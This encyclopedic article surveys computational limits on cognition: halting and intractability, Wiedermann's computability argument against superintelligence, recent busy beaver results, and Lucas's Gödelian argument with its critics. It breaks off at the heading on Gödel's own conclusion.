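# Computational limits on cognition in humans and machines

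## What it means for cognition to have a limit

Computational limits on cognition are bounds that mathematics, information theory or physics place on what a brain or a thinking machine can do. Research on them goes back to the 1930s, when the British mathematician Alan Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that some well-defined mathematical problems cannot be solved by any step-by-step method. Much of the current interest comes from a dispute about superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human level (authors differ over whether greater speed alone counts). Some researchers argue that general principles of information processing limit intelligence too tightly for superintelligence to be possible. Others agree that there is a limit but place it enormously far above the human brain.

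That dispute mixes the claim that a limit exists with the claim that humans are near it. An argument against superintelligence usually needs both, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The speed of light limits every vehicle, but that is no reason to think trains are already about as fast as they can get. Similarly, a proof that no mind can solve every problem leaves open whether some mind could solve far more problems than people do, or solve the same ones a million times faster. People could also be very close to limits set by slow neurons and a small skull while any general limit is far away.

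### Minds as information-processing systems

An information-processing system is anything that takes in signals, changes its internal state according to rules, and produces outputs. Brains and computers are examples. Cognition is the collecting, storing, processing and use of information by such a system, including perception, learning, reasoning and decision-making.

Computationalism goes a step further and holds that cognition is a kind of computation. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) traces the idea to the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and treats it as a group of related positions. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that networks of neurons carry out the computations behind mental activity. Classical computationalists think the mind applies rules to language-like symbols, while connectionists think it works as a network of simple units whose connections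 change with learning.

The disagreement that matters most for limits is over what "computation" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* distinguishes a generic sense, in which computation is just information processing, from stronger senses, in which it is the digital, step-by-step kind that Turing analysed. Almost anyone can accept computationalism in the generic sense, but few limits follow from it. If cognition is computation in the stronger sense, theorems about computers also apply to minds.

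Some critics worry that the label "computing" is too broad to mean anything, since with enough ingenuity one can apply it to a wall or a bucket of water. Defenders reply that a physical system computes only if its parts are organised in the right way to manipulate some physical property, such as the timing of nerve impulses, by a step-by-step procedure. On that account, as Colombo explains, silicon chips and neurons could carry out the same computation, which is the reason to expect them to meet the same limits. Other critics reject computationalism outright, because they think it cannot account for consciousness or understanding, or because it neglects the body and its metabolism.

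### Problems that no procedure can solve

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step procedure. It has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. At each step it reads one symbol, and the rules determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which internal state it enters next. Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine on its tape, and modern general-purpose computers follow that design.

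A computability limit is a bound on which problems any procedure can solve, however much time it has. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Running the program and waiting can't always settle this, because a program that is still running might stop later. Strachey heard a proof from Turing in 1953 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, and later published a short one (Strachey, 1965).

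Suppose a checker, T, takes any program and always outputs the right answer, "stops" or "never stops". We could then write a program P that begins by running T on P itself. If T outputs "stops", P enters an endless loop. If T outputs "never stops", P stops at once. Either way, T is wrong about P, so no checker can be right about every program.

The halting theorem rules out only a perfect general checker, one that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop. According to *The Halting Problem*, a set of UC Santa Cruz lecture notes, a patient person with programming experience can sometimes tell whether a given program will stop. Software can sometimes do so too, and the proof allows for an endless series of better partial checkers. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how clever a mind can get.

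The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on the unlimited tape. A closed, deterministic machine with N possible states must either stop within N steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so an observer with enough memory could find out whether it halts by watching it. But N can be enormous, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Real brains and computers have finite memories, so they run into limits on time and memory before undecidability becomes an obstacle.

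### Problems that cost too much

An intractable problem is one that a procedure can solve in principle, but the time or memory needed grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases cannot be solved in practice. One example is deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. A truth table answers this by trying all 2ⁿ settings. A person could do this by rote with pencil and paper, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that the method becomes unworkable in practice beyond a few variables.

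Computer scientists call an algorithm's running time polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A running time of 2ⁿ is exponential. At a billion steps per second, n² and 2ⁿ steps compare as follows.

| Size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
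| 70 | 4.9 microseconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when the cost of a problem grows exponentially. In the same running time, a computer a million times faster can handle problems 1,000 times larger if the cost is n², but problems with only about 20 more variables if the cost is 2ⁿ.

The truth table is a crude method, and a clever one might take far fewer steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a short piece of evidence lets anyone check a "yes" quickly. For the formula, that evidence is a setting of its variables that makes it true. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of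 cities is NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns a problem in general, and individual cases can still be solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. The proof that no shorter tour existed was not finished until May 2004, and it took the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which dates from 1971. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that most researchers expect the two classes to differ. In late 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a restricted version of the formula problem. These algorithms refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must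 grow like 2 raised to some fixed multiple of n. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, both companies also published proofs on 23 November that an algebraic counterpart of P differs from the algebraic counterpart of NP. Neither result settles P versus NP. An argument that cognition is limited because some task is NP-hard therefore rests on a widely believed conjecture, and it should not assume that the time required is fully exponential.

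### Limits on storage, transmission and matter

A capacity limit is a bound on how much information a system can hold, or pass on at once or per second. Information is measured in bits, and the result of one fair coin toss carries one bit. A choice among 26 equally likely letters carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Predictable messages carry less. The average information is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each, so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits per toss. A memory with N distinguishable states can hold at most log₂ N bits.

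Noise reduces how much information a channel can carry. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes and above which no coding can. A line that carries binary digits and flips one in ten at random, for example, has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per digit. The theorem also applies to an optic nerve or a fibre-optic cable, but the capacity of each has to be worked out from measurements of its own signal and noise, and a low capacity in one is no evidence about the other.

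Physical limits follow from the laws of physics for a given mass, volume, energy or temperature. They bound how much energy computing uses, how fast a system can compute and how densely it can store information. Physical limits and capacity limits apply to a brain whichever theory of thought is right. Limits from computability and complexity apply to people only if a further premise holds.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

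The Church-Turing thesis does not contain that premise, though it is often cited as the source. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the desired result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could follow with only paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity.

Turing's main argument for the Church-Turing thesis starts from a human clerk doing sums. The clerk can recognise only finitely many kinds of symbol, can see only a limited number of squares of the page at a glance, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing showed that a machine can do the work of a clerk with these limits. The logician Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but objected that the mind in use "is not static, but constantly developing". Turing did not think the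 thesis could be proved. The evidence for it is that every serious attempt to define an effective method has arrived at the same class of problems.

A broader version of the thesis, covering far more than rote calculation, circulates widely. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, takes it to mean that if a Turing machine cannot solve a problem, neither can human thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments of the 1930s give no support to the idea that a Turing machine can simulate any brain. That idea is a separate, empirical thesis whose truth depends on the laws of physics.

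Logic alone cannot show that the halting theorem applies to people. Imagine a machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, it finishes infinitely many steps in two moments, so it could run any program and then report whether the program ever stopped. Such a machine involves no contradiction, but whether real physics allows anything that can compute more than a Turing machine is an open question. No known process in the brain requires such physics, which is a good reason, though not a proof, to expect that the theorem applies to people.

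Applying complexity limits to brains requires a separate premise, the extended Church-Turing thesis. According to this thesis, if a physical device can solve a problem in time T(n), a Turing machine can solve it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. If the thesis is true, a task that is intractable for computers is also intractable for brains. The thesis is also an empirical claim, and researchers still debate whether quantum computers refute it.

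### Whose limit, and at what cost

Some limits on cognition apply to every system, while others apply to only one kind of system. For example, a person can keep only a handful of unrelated digits in mind for a few seconds, but can get around this limit by writing them down, and computers don't have it. Experiments on human memory or attention measure limits of this second type, and it takes a separate argument to show that any of them reflects a principle that machines must also obey.

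A limit in principle also differs from a limit at a given budget of time, energy or memory. No amount of these makes a perfect halting checker possible. The proof about the Swedish tour was possible, but it took about 85 machine-years on the computers of 2004 and would have been hopeless for a roomful of clerks. Limits of this second type shift when budgets grow, methods improve or the goal is relaxed. By June 2003, long before the proof was complete, researchers knew that Helsgaun's tour was within a hundredth of one percent of the best possible. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the practical benefits that a proof of P = NP would promise. Everyday intelligence mostly needs only good answers, so a limit on finding perfect ones may constrain it very little.

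The main positions start from different kinds of limit. Jiří Wiedermann, a Czech computer scientist, argues from computability that no increase in computing power will make machines superintelligent. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human mathematical understanding exceeds what any computer can do, so people and machines do not share a limit. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and others argue that intractability constrains both brains and machines. Yingxu Wang, who founded the field of cognitive informatics in 2002, models the brain's internal information processing and applies the models to machines. Those who expect superintelligence, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reply that physics permits far more computation than a brain performs.

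## The argument that humans and machines share one computability limit

In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (*Cognitive Computation*, 2012), Jiří Wiedermann argues against Ray Kurzweil's forecast that exponential growth in computing will continue until machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than all of human civilisation. Wiedermann defines superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle, and he argues that no amount of growth in computing will produce it.

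Wiedermann argues that humans and machines share one computability limit, but he does not derive it directly from Turing's halting theorem. He first argues that minds, natural or artificial, can in a certain sense do more than any Turing machine, and that infinitely many levels of ability lie above the human one. He then argues that there is no known way to reach those higher levels.

### Finite minds and unending lineages

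The argument assumes computationalism and a broad notion of a cognitive system, which includes people together with their tools. For example, an astronomer, the Hubble telescope and the computers on the ground count as a single cognitive system.

Wiedermann infers that any one system has only finitely many distinguishable configurations, because its size is finite. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can store at most about 10³¹ bits, which allows about 2 to the power 10³¹ configurations. He concludes that any finite cognitive system is computationally equivalent to an interactive finite transducer, a device with a fixed, finite set of states that reads a stream of input symbols one at a time. Its current state and the current symbol together determine its next state and its output. A turnstile is a transducer with two states, locked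 and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. On Wiedermann's view, a brain is also equivalent to a transducer, but one with far more states.

He calls this equivalence a thesis because "finite cognitive system" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove it. Designing a finite cognitive system that does something no transducer can do would refute it.

A transducer can learn only by moving among the states it already has, but over many generations the hardware of species and computer systems also changes. Wiedermann models them with an evolving automaton, an infinite sequence of transducers in which each one keeps some of the states of the one before. A schedule fixes when each transducer replaces its predecessor, and the shared states carry information forward. Only one transducer is active at any moment, and it is finite. But there need not be an algorithm that could list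 the whole sequence, which may depend on evolutionary accidents, for example.

### What advice adds to a Turing machine

Wiedermann measures the power of an evolving automaton by comparing it with an interactive Turing machine, a modified Turing machine that reads an endless stream of input and keeps the contents of its tape from one item to the next. This lets it follow a rule such as "if you accepted the last item, reject this one", which an ordinary Turing machine can't do because it starts every run with a clean tape.

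Advice considerably extends what a machine can compute. It is an extra string of symbols that depends only on the input's length, so all inputs of length 20 come with the same advice. The advice has to exist, but there need not be a procedure for producing it.

Wiedermann's example is advice for the halting problem. For instance, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, programs that are 20 bits long. The advice for this length is a program q that runs longest among those that stop. To find out whether another 20-bit program p stops, the machine runs p and q side by side until q finishes. If p has stopped by then, the answer is "stops". If p is still running, it has run longer than every 20-bit program that stops, so the answer is "never stops". These 20 bits of advice are enough to settle the halting question for every 20-bit program, and a suitable string exists for every other length too.

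This doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because no procedure can produce all these strings. If one could, combining it with the machine that uses the strings would give a perfect halting checker.

Wiedermann lets the length of the advice grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Without that restriction, the advice for inputs of length n could be a table of the answers for all 2ⁿ possible inputs, which would be enough to solve any yes-or-no problem.

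In earlier work, Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, had proved that evolving automata and interactive Turing machines with advice have the same computational power. A Turing machine can imitate a lineage if its advice fully describes the next transducer at each handover. A lineage can imitate the Turing machine because each transducer can have the current advice built into its rules, and a larger transducer can take over whenever the advice changes or the machine needs more memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann then proposed the extended Turing machine paradigm, which defines a computational process as any process that these two models can capture. Wiedermann adds that cognitive systems are among these processes. Since the right advice solves the halting problem, he concludes that cognitive systems have super-Turing power, meaning that they can do things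 no ordinary Turing machine can.

Machines with more advice can also solve more problems. A given machine with 10 bits of advice can respond to the inputs of one length in at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) different ways. There are 32 inputs of length 5 and about 4.3 billion ways to assign "yes" or "no" to them, so the machine cannot produce most of those assignments. Theorems based on this idea establish infinite hierarchies of problems, in which each level contains problems that machines at lower levels cannot solve. Wiedermann thinks that many of these levels correspond roughly to human intelligence and that infinitely many lie above it.

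### Where Wiedermann places human intelligence

Wiedermann uses the arithmetical hierarchy to describe people's computational limits more exactly. The hierarchy classifies questions by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" they need. It starts with a relation R that a computer can check in finite time for any particular numbers.

| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
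| Σ₁ | Is there an x for which R(x) holds? | Does this program ever stop? |
| Π₁ | Does R(x) hold for every x? | Does this program run forever? |
| Σ₂ | Is there an x such that R(x, y) holds for every y? | Does this program stop on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | Is there, for every x, a y for which R(x, y) holds? | Does this program stop on every input? |

In the Σ₁ example, x is a number of steps and R(x) is the claim that the program stops within x steps. In the Σ₂ example, x is a cutoff, and y is a pair consisting of an input above the cutoff and a number of steps. R(x, y) is the claim that the program does not stop on that input within that many steps.

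If the answer to a Σ₁ question is "yes", a search through x = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a number that confirms it. No procedure can confirm every "no" answer to Σ₁ questions, and for Σ₂ questions in general, no procedure can confirm every "yes" either.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen devised the red-green Turing machine, which corresponds to the Σ₂ level, and described it in *Computation as an unbounded process*. It works like an ordinary Turing machine except that it has no halting state and every state is either red or green. The machine runs forever, and its answer is the colour in which it settles. A switch from one colour to the other counts as a change of mind.

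Such a machine can solve the halting problem in a weak sense. Any ordinary machine can be modified so that its halting state is green and loops back to itself, while every other state is red. If the original machine would stop after 500 steps on a given input, the new one shows red for 500 steps and green ever after. If the original would run forever, the new one always shows red. The final colour is always right, and the colour changes at most once. But someone who has watched a million red steps doesn't know whether the next will be green.

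Σ₂ questions can require a red-green machine to change its answer more times. To test whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs, the machine can run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, showing green except for a flash of red whenever it finds another input on which the program stops. The machine eventually settles on green if there are finitely many such inputs, and keeps flashing red forever if there are infinitely many. Red-green machines can settle on green for exactly the "yes" cases of a problem if and only if the problem is in Σ₂. If they must also settle on red for every "no", they can handle only the problems in both Σ₂ and Π₂, which include the halting problem.

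Wiedermann proposes that Σ₂ is an upper bound on human-level intelligence, whether or not people use computers. He thinks the red-green machine informally captures how a person wavers between "yes" and "no" over a hard problem. He also cites Roger Penrose's suggestion that the human mind might be able to decide Σ₂ statements, and similar conclusions from logicians and philosophers who have studied unending computation.

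### Levels that exist but that nobody can reach

Infinitely many levels of ability lie above the human one, yet Wiedermann denies that machines will reach them. These claims are compatible because his proof of super-Turing power shows only that suitable advice exists. At least one 20-bit string is correct halting advice for length 20, and a lineage that happened to receive a correct string at every length would solve the halting problem, but the proof gives no way to get the strings.

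A lucky guess wouldn't help much either, because there is no general way to recognise one. Running the program q to its end proves that q stops, but it doesn't prove that the other 20-bit programs still running at that point will never stop. Wiedermann concludes that the power exists in theory, but that nobody can deliberately use it to solve a particular uncomputable problem.

Wiedermann thinks general relativity may offer the only theoretically promising way past the limit. Some solutions of its equations would let a computer near a black hole run forever while an observer waits only a finite time, much as with the imaginary machine that halves the duration of each step. He says that any progress depends on progress in relativistic physics.

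Someone might try to replace advice with computing power by running a program for a very long time and assuming that it will never stop if it hasn't stopped yet. Wiedermann's reply uses the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Its value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape and does eventually stop. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state, two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop.

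A computable function that was at least as large as S(n) for every n would also give a perfect test for halting. No such test exists, so S must outgrow every computable function. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *The Busy Beaver Upper-Bound Principle*, give a computer-checked proof of the key step, that any upper bound on S would decide halting. Computing power that grows exponentially, or at any faster computable rate, therefore cannot keep up with the time that the brute-force method needs.

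Even small machines can run for an enormous number of steps before they stop. Wiedermann quotes a result by the mathematician Milton Green that some machines with ten states stop only after more steps than a tower of powers 3^3^3^… with 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

### What has happened to the busy beaver since 2012

Wiedermann's paper gives a running time of 47,176,870 steps for five-state machines, but lists the busy beaver values as known only for fewer than five states. At the time, nobody had ruled out a five-state machine that ran longer and still stopped. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no such machine exists, which an online collaboration completed in 2024. The known values are now S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

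The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and runs in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. Most of the work was writing deciders, algorithms that each determine whether the machines in one large family halt. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ seemingly chaotic steps before it enters an endless loop. The check takes about ten hours on an ordinary laptop, according to bbchallenge's announcement of the result, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*.

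For six states, Wiedermann quotes a lower bound of 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps, a 2007 record that Pavel Kropitz had already beaten by a wide margin in 2010. The current figures need a special notation, in which 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best bound comes from a machine that an anonymous contributor, mxdys, found in June 2025. It runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps and then stops. Reading from the right, 10↑↑8.1 is a tower of about eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the same contributor had set the previous record nine days earlier.

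These numbers illustrate Wiedermann's point about exponential growth. If computers doubled in speed every year, the number of years before one could run 10↑↑n steps in a second would be roughly the logarithm of 10↑↑n, which is itself a tower of tens only one level shorter.

But nobody ran the six-state champion for that long. People know roughly how long it runs because they worked out rules that each summarise an enormous number of steps and reasoned about those rules. This weakens the brute-force part of Wiedermann's argument. No computable growth in speed can keep up with the busy beaver function, but a system that finds the right proof doesn't need that speed. The halting theorem rules out only a method that would find such proofs in every case.

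People have been bad at guessing which busy beaver values can be proved in practice. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of S(4) twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, which now has a computer-checked proof.

Six-state machines may be a different matter, because some of them encode number problems that look very hard. The best-known example is Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives its exact rules, which amount to repeatedly updating a counter that starts at 0 and a number *n* that starts at 4. If *n* is even, it becomes 3*n*/2 + 2 and the counter goes up by 2. If *n* is odd, it becomes (3*n* + 3)/2 and the counter goes down by 1. The machine stops if *n* is odd when the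 counter is at 0.

The number goes 4, 8, 14, 23, 36 and the counter goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 5. If odd and even numbers come up about equally often, the counter rises by half a point per step on average, so it will almost certainly never get back to 0, though nobody has proved this. The rules resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved puzzle about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The mathematician John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all questions about a general family of such rules.

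By 30 October 2026 mxdys's list of unsettled six-state machines was down to 1,303, or 608 if machines with equivalent behaviour count once. AI systems have helped a great deal to shorten it, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), credits them with much of a jump in solved machines that September. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system around the company's Gemini model that observes a machine's run, conjectures compact rules for its behaviour, and proves them in the proof assistant Lean. It found and proved rules for eleven six-state machines that had no previously documented analysis. It is still unknown whether those eleven ever stop, because the system turned each halting question into an arithmetic question that it could not answer, and people get stuck in much the same way.

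For larger n, the obstacle is the axioms that mathematicians use, usually those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). One can build a Turing machine that goes through every possible proof in ZF and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove that it does. If the machine has n states, ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(n) either.

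Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it had 7,910 states. Others had reached 432 by August 2025, and four more improvements followed in October 2026, several with the help of ChatGPT or Claude. The smallest known machine, announced on 21 October, has 215 states and a computer-checked proof. The result still holds with the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians also accept. The smallest possible such machine has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that the number is at most 20, and after the new six-state records he wrote in a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to adjust his expectations downwards.

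Humans and machines that reason from the same axioms reach this barrier at the same point, which fits Wiedermann's picture. But where the barrier falls depends on the axioms. Most mathematicians are confident that ZF is consistent, and so that the 215-state machine runs forever, although ZF can't prove it. A person or a machine could adopt a stronger theory that does prove it, and would then reach the same kind of barrier at some larger number of states.

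### How much of this applies to actual brains and computers

Wiedermann himself describes every actual brain and computer as a finite transducer, and an ordinary Turing machine can do anything a finite transducer does. Super-Turing power belongs only to a lineage that never ends. If a lineage stops after a million members, one very large transducer can do the work of all of them, because it can hold all their states and keep track of when to switch from one to the next. So an ordinary Turing machine could do everything people have done so far, including what they did with books and instruments.

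Even an unending lineage has extra power only if it keeps receiving uncomputable information. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016), a formal study of such machines, attributes the gap to uncomputable advice. Ordinary interactive machines cannot evaluate this advice, so they cannot imitate a machine that has it. It isn't obvious that nature supplies such information. Random events aren't enough, because although a coin tossed forever produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one, the chance that the sequence would let a machine decide the halting problem is zero.

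Other computer scientists have made stronger claims for interaction. *Practical intractability* (2012) criticises three of them, Peter Wegner, Dina Goldin and Eugene Eberbach, but not Wiedermann. It argues that their super-Turing machines cannot be physically built, and that Turing's own theory of machines that consult an outside source already accounts rigorously for interaction. The same point applies to advice. If a machine solves the halting problem using a string that already contains the solution, credit for the solution belongs to whatever supplied the string.

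Wiedermann's later work is more careful about this. In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) apply the same framework to the AI systems behind chatbots. Their "extended Church-Turing thesis" is the extended Turing machine paradigm renamed, and is unrelated to the thesis of the same name about polynomial running times. They argue that a trained language model that no longer changes is equivalent to a finite transducer, while an unending sequence of ever more capable models is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with advice. They still call such a sequence super-Turing, but explain that they mean only that interactive Turing machines without advice cannot imitate it, not that it can solve undecidable problems. The 2012 paper, by contrast, had demonstrated super-Turing power by solving the halting problem with advice.

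They also suggest that being finite-state devices explains why language models do badly at planning, simple arithmetic and other tasks that their training data doesn't cover well. But on Wiedermann's account people are finite transducers too, so finiteness alone can't explain a weakness that models have and people lack. Finiteness also does little to rule out hard reasoning, since the Gemini system that proved new theorems about busy beaver machines is finite as well. The 2024 paper draws no conclusion about superintelligence.

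Classifying systems by computability is too coarse to compare minds. It puts a turnstile, a mouse, a mathematician and a data centre on the same level, because all of them are finite transducers. Sharing that level is therefore no reason to think that machines cannot be far ahead of mathematicians.

Wiedermann's definition of superintelligence has the same effect. A beginner with unlimited time and paper could play perfect chess, because the number of possible positions is finite and a mechanical search would eventually cover them all. In principle, the beginner can do whatever the best chess program can. Wiedermann expects future systems to solve the problems that people can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably". The argument does not rule out a machine that does a century of mathematics in an afternoon without mistakes, which many people would call superintelligent.

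Wiedermann's Σ₂ bound covers human intelligence aided by computers, so a machine could outdo every unaided person without exceeding it. This makes his comparison less demanding than it sounds. On this reading his conclusion is plausible, but it amounts to little more than the claim that neither people nor their computers can get around Turing's theorem.

The Σ₂ bound has little support. Nothing in the lineage model leads to it, because advice can carry information from any level of the arithmetical hierarchy or beyond. A single bit of advice for each input length is enough to encode an arbitrary infinite list of yes-or-no answers. The bound has to come from the comparison with red-green machines. A red-green machine can revise its answer, but given unlimited time it is guaranteed to settle on the right one for every question of a certain type. People also change their minds about hard problems,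 but no one has shown that they have the same guarantee. An ordinary laptop could run a red-green program too, so the comparison doesn't show that people can compute more than machines.

Wiedermann also points out that people sometimes settle particular questions of the Σ₂ type, such as whether a perfect halting checker exists. That is weak evidence, since the arithmetical hierarchy classifies infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. For any finite list of such questions, some program likewise prints the right answers, and a person can answer only finitely many questions in a lifetime.

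Penrose's suggestion about what human mathematicians can do does not fit easily with this argument, because he denies that people and machines share a limit.

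## The argument that human minds exceed any computer

Penrose claims that the limit on computation applies to machines but not to people. He bases this claim on the incompleteness theorems that Gödel published in 1931. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas made a similar argument decades before Penrose.

### Gödel's theorems and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, defined exactly enough that a machine can check any proof. A machine can list everything a formal system proves by working through all possible proofs. Conversely, any machine that prints mathematical statements by fixed rules corresponds to some formal system. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

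Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent formal system containing simple arithmetic leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. For each such system, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove G false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

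The second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. The system can reproduce the reasoning about G, so it can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind:

1. A machine follows a finite set of definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the ones that some formal system proves.
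2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel statement of that system.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this statement is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
5. This holds for every machine that anyone could propose, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Adding the missing statement to the machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel statement of its own. A built-in routine that keeps adding Gödel statements forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule describes the routine, so Gödel's construction applies to the machine with the routine included.

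Turing had objected that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, and that other machines could answer the question it cannot. Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas finds something it cannot do. He granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect.

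### Whether people can know that the system is consistent

Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and the machine can prove this too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that its system is consistent. A system that captured all human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody has explained how a person could inspect it and see that it will never contradict itself.

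Even for a short formal system, it can be hard to tell by inspection whether the system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of the standard axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search for a counterexample never succeeds. If it is false, the search will find a counterexample that can be verified in arithmetic, so the system is inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent. Knowing whether the system is consistent therefore requires settling the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years when Koellner wrote.

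A mind that could always tell whether a formal system is consistent could solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. For any program, one can add the statement "this program never stops" to the axioms of arithmetic, and the resulting system is consistent exactly if the program never stops. Lucas would therefore be assuming what he set out to prove if he granted this ability to an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory.

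Lucas knew that his argument required human minds to be consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, since such a system proves every statement, including its own Gödel statement. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thought that a mind could reasonably affirm its own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible without that assumption.

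This is a decent reply to Putnam, but it doesn't justify step 3. Believing that one's own reasoning is broadly consistent is different from knowing that a particular enormous program is consistent. A machine could also assume that it is consistent without proving it.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Logicians later made this idea precise with axioms about arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mind can prove. The axioms make generous assumptions about the mind, for example that it knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner explains the results as follows.

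| Claim | Do the axioms allow it? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove. | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| The idealised mind knows that some such machine exists. | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be its equal. | No | William Reinhardt |

The difference is like that between knowing that somebody in a crowd shares your birthday and knowing who it is. Lucas's argument supports only the "no" in the last row. Koellner concludes that nobody can derive Lucas's claim from these axioms, which seem to cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly assumed.

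### Gödel's own conclusion

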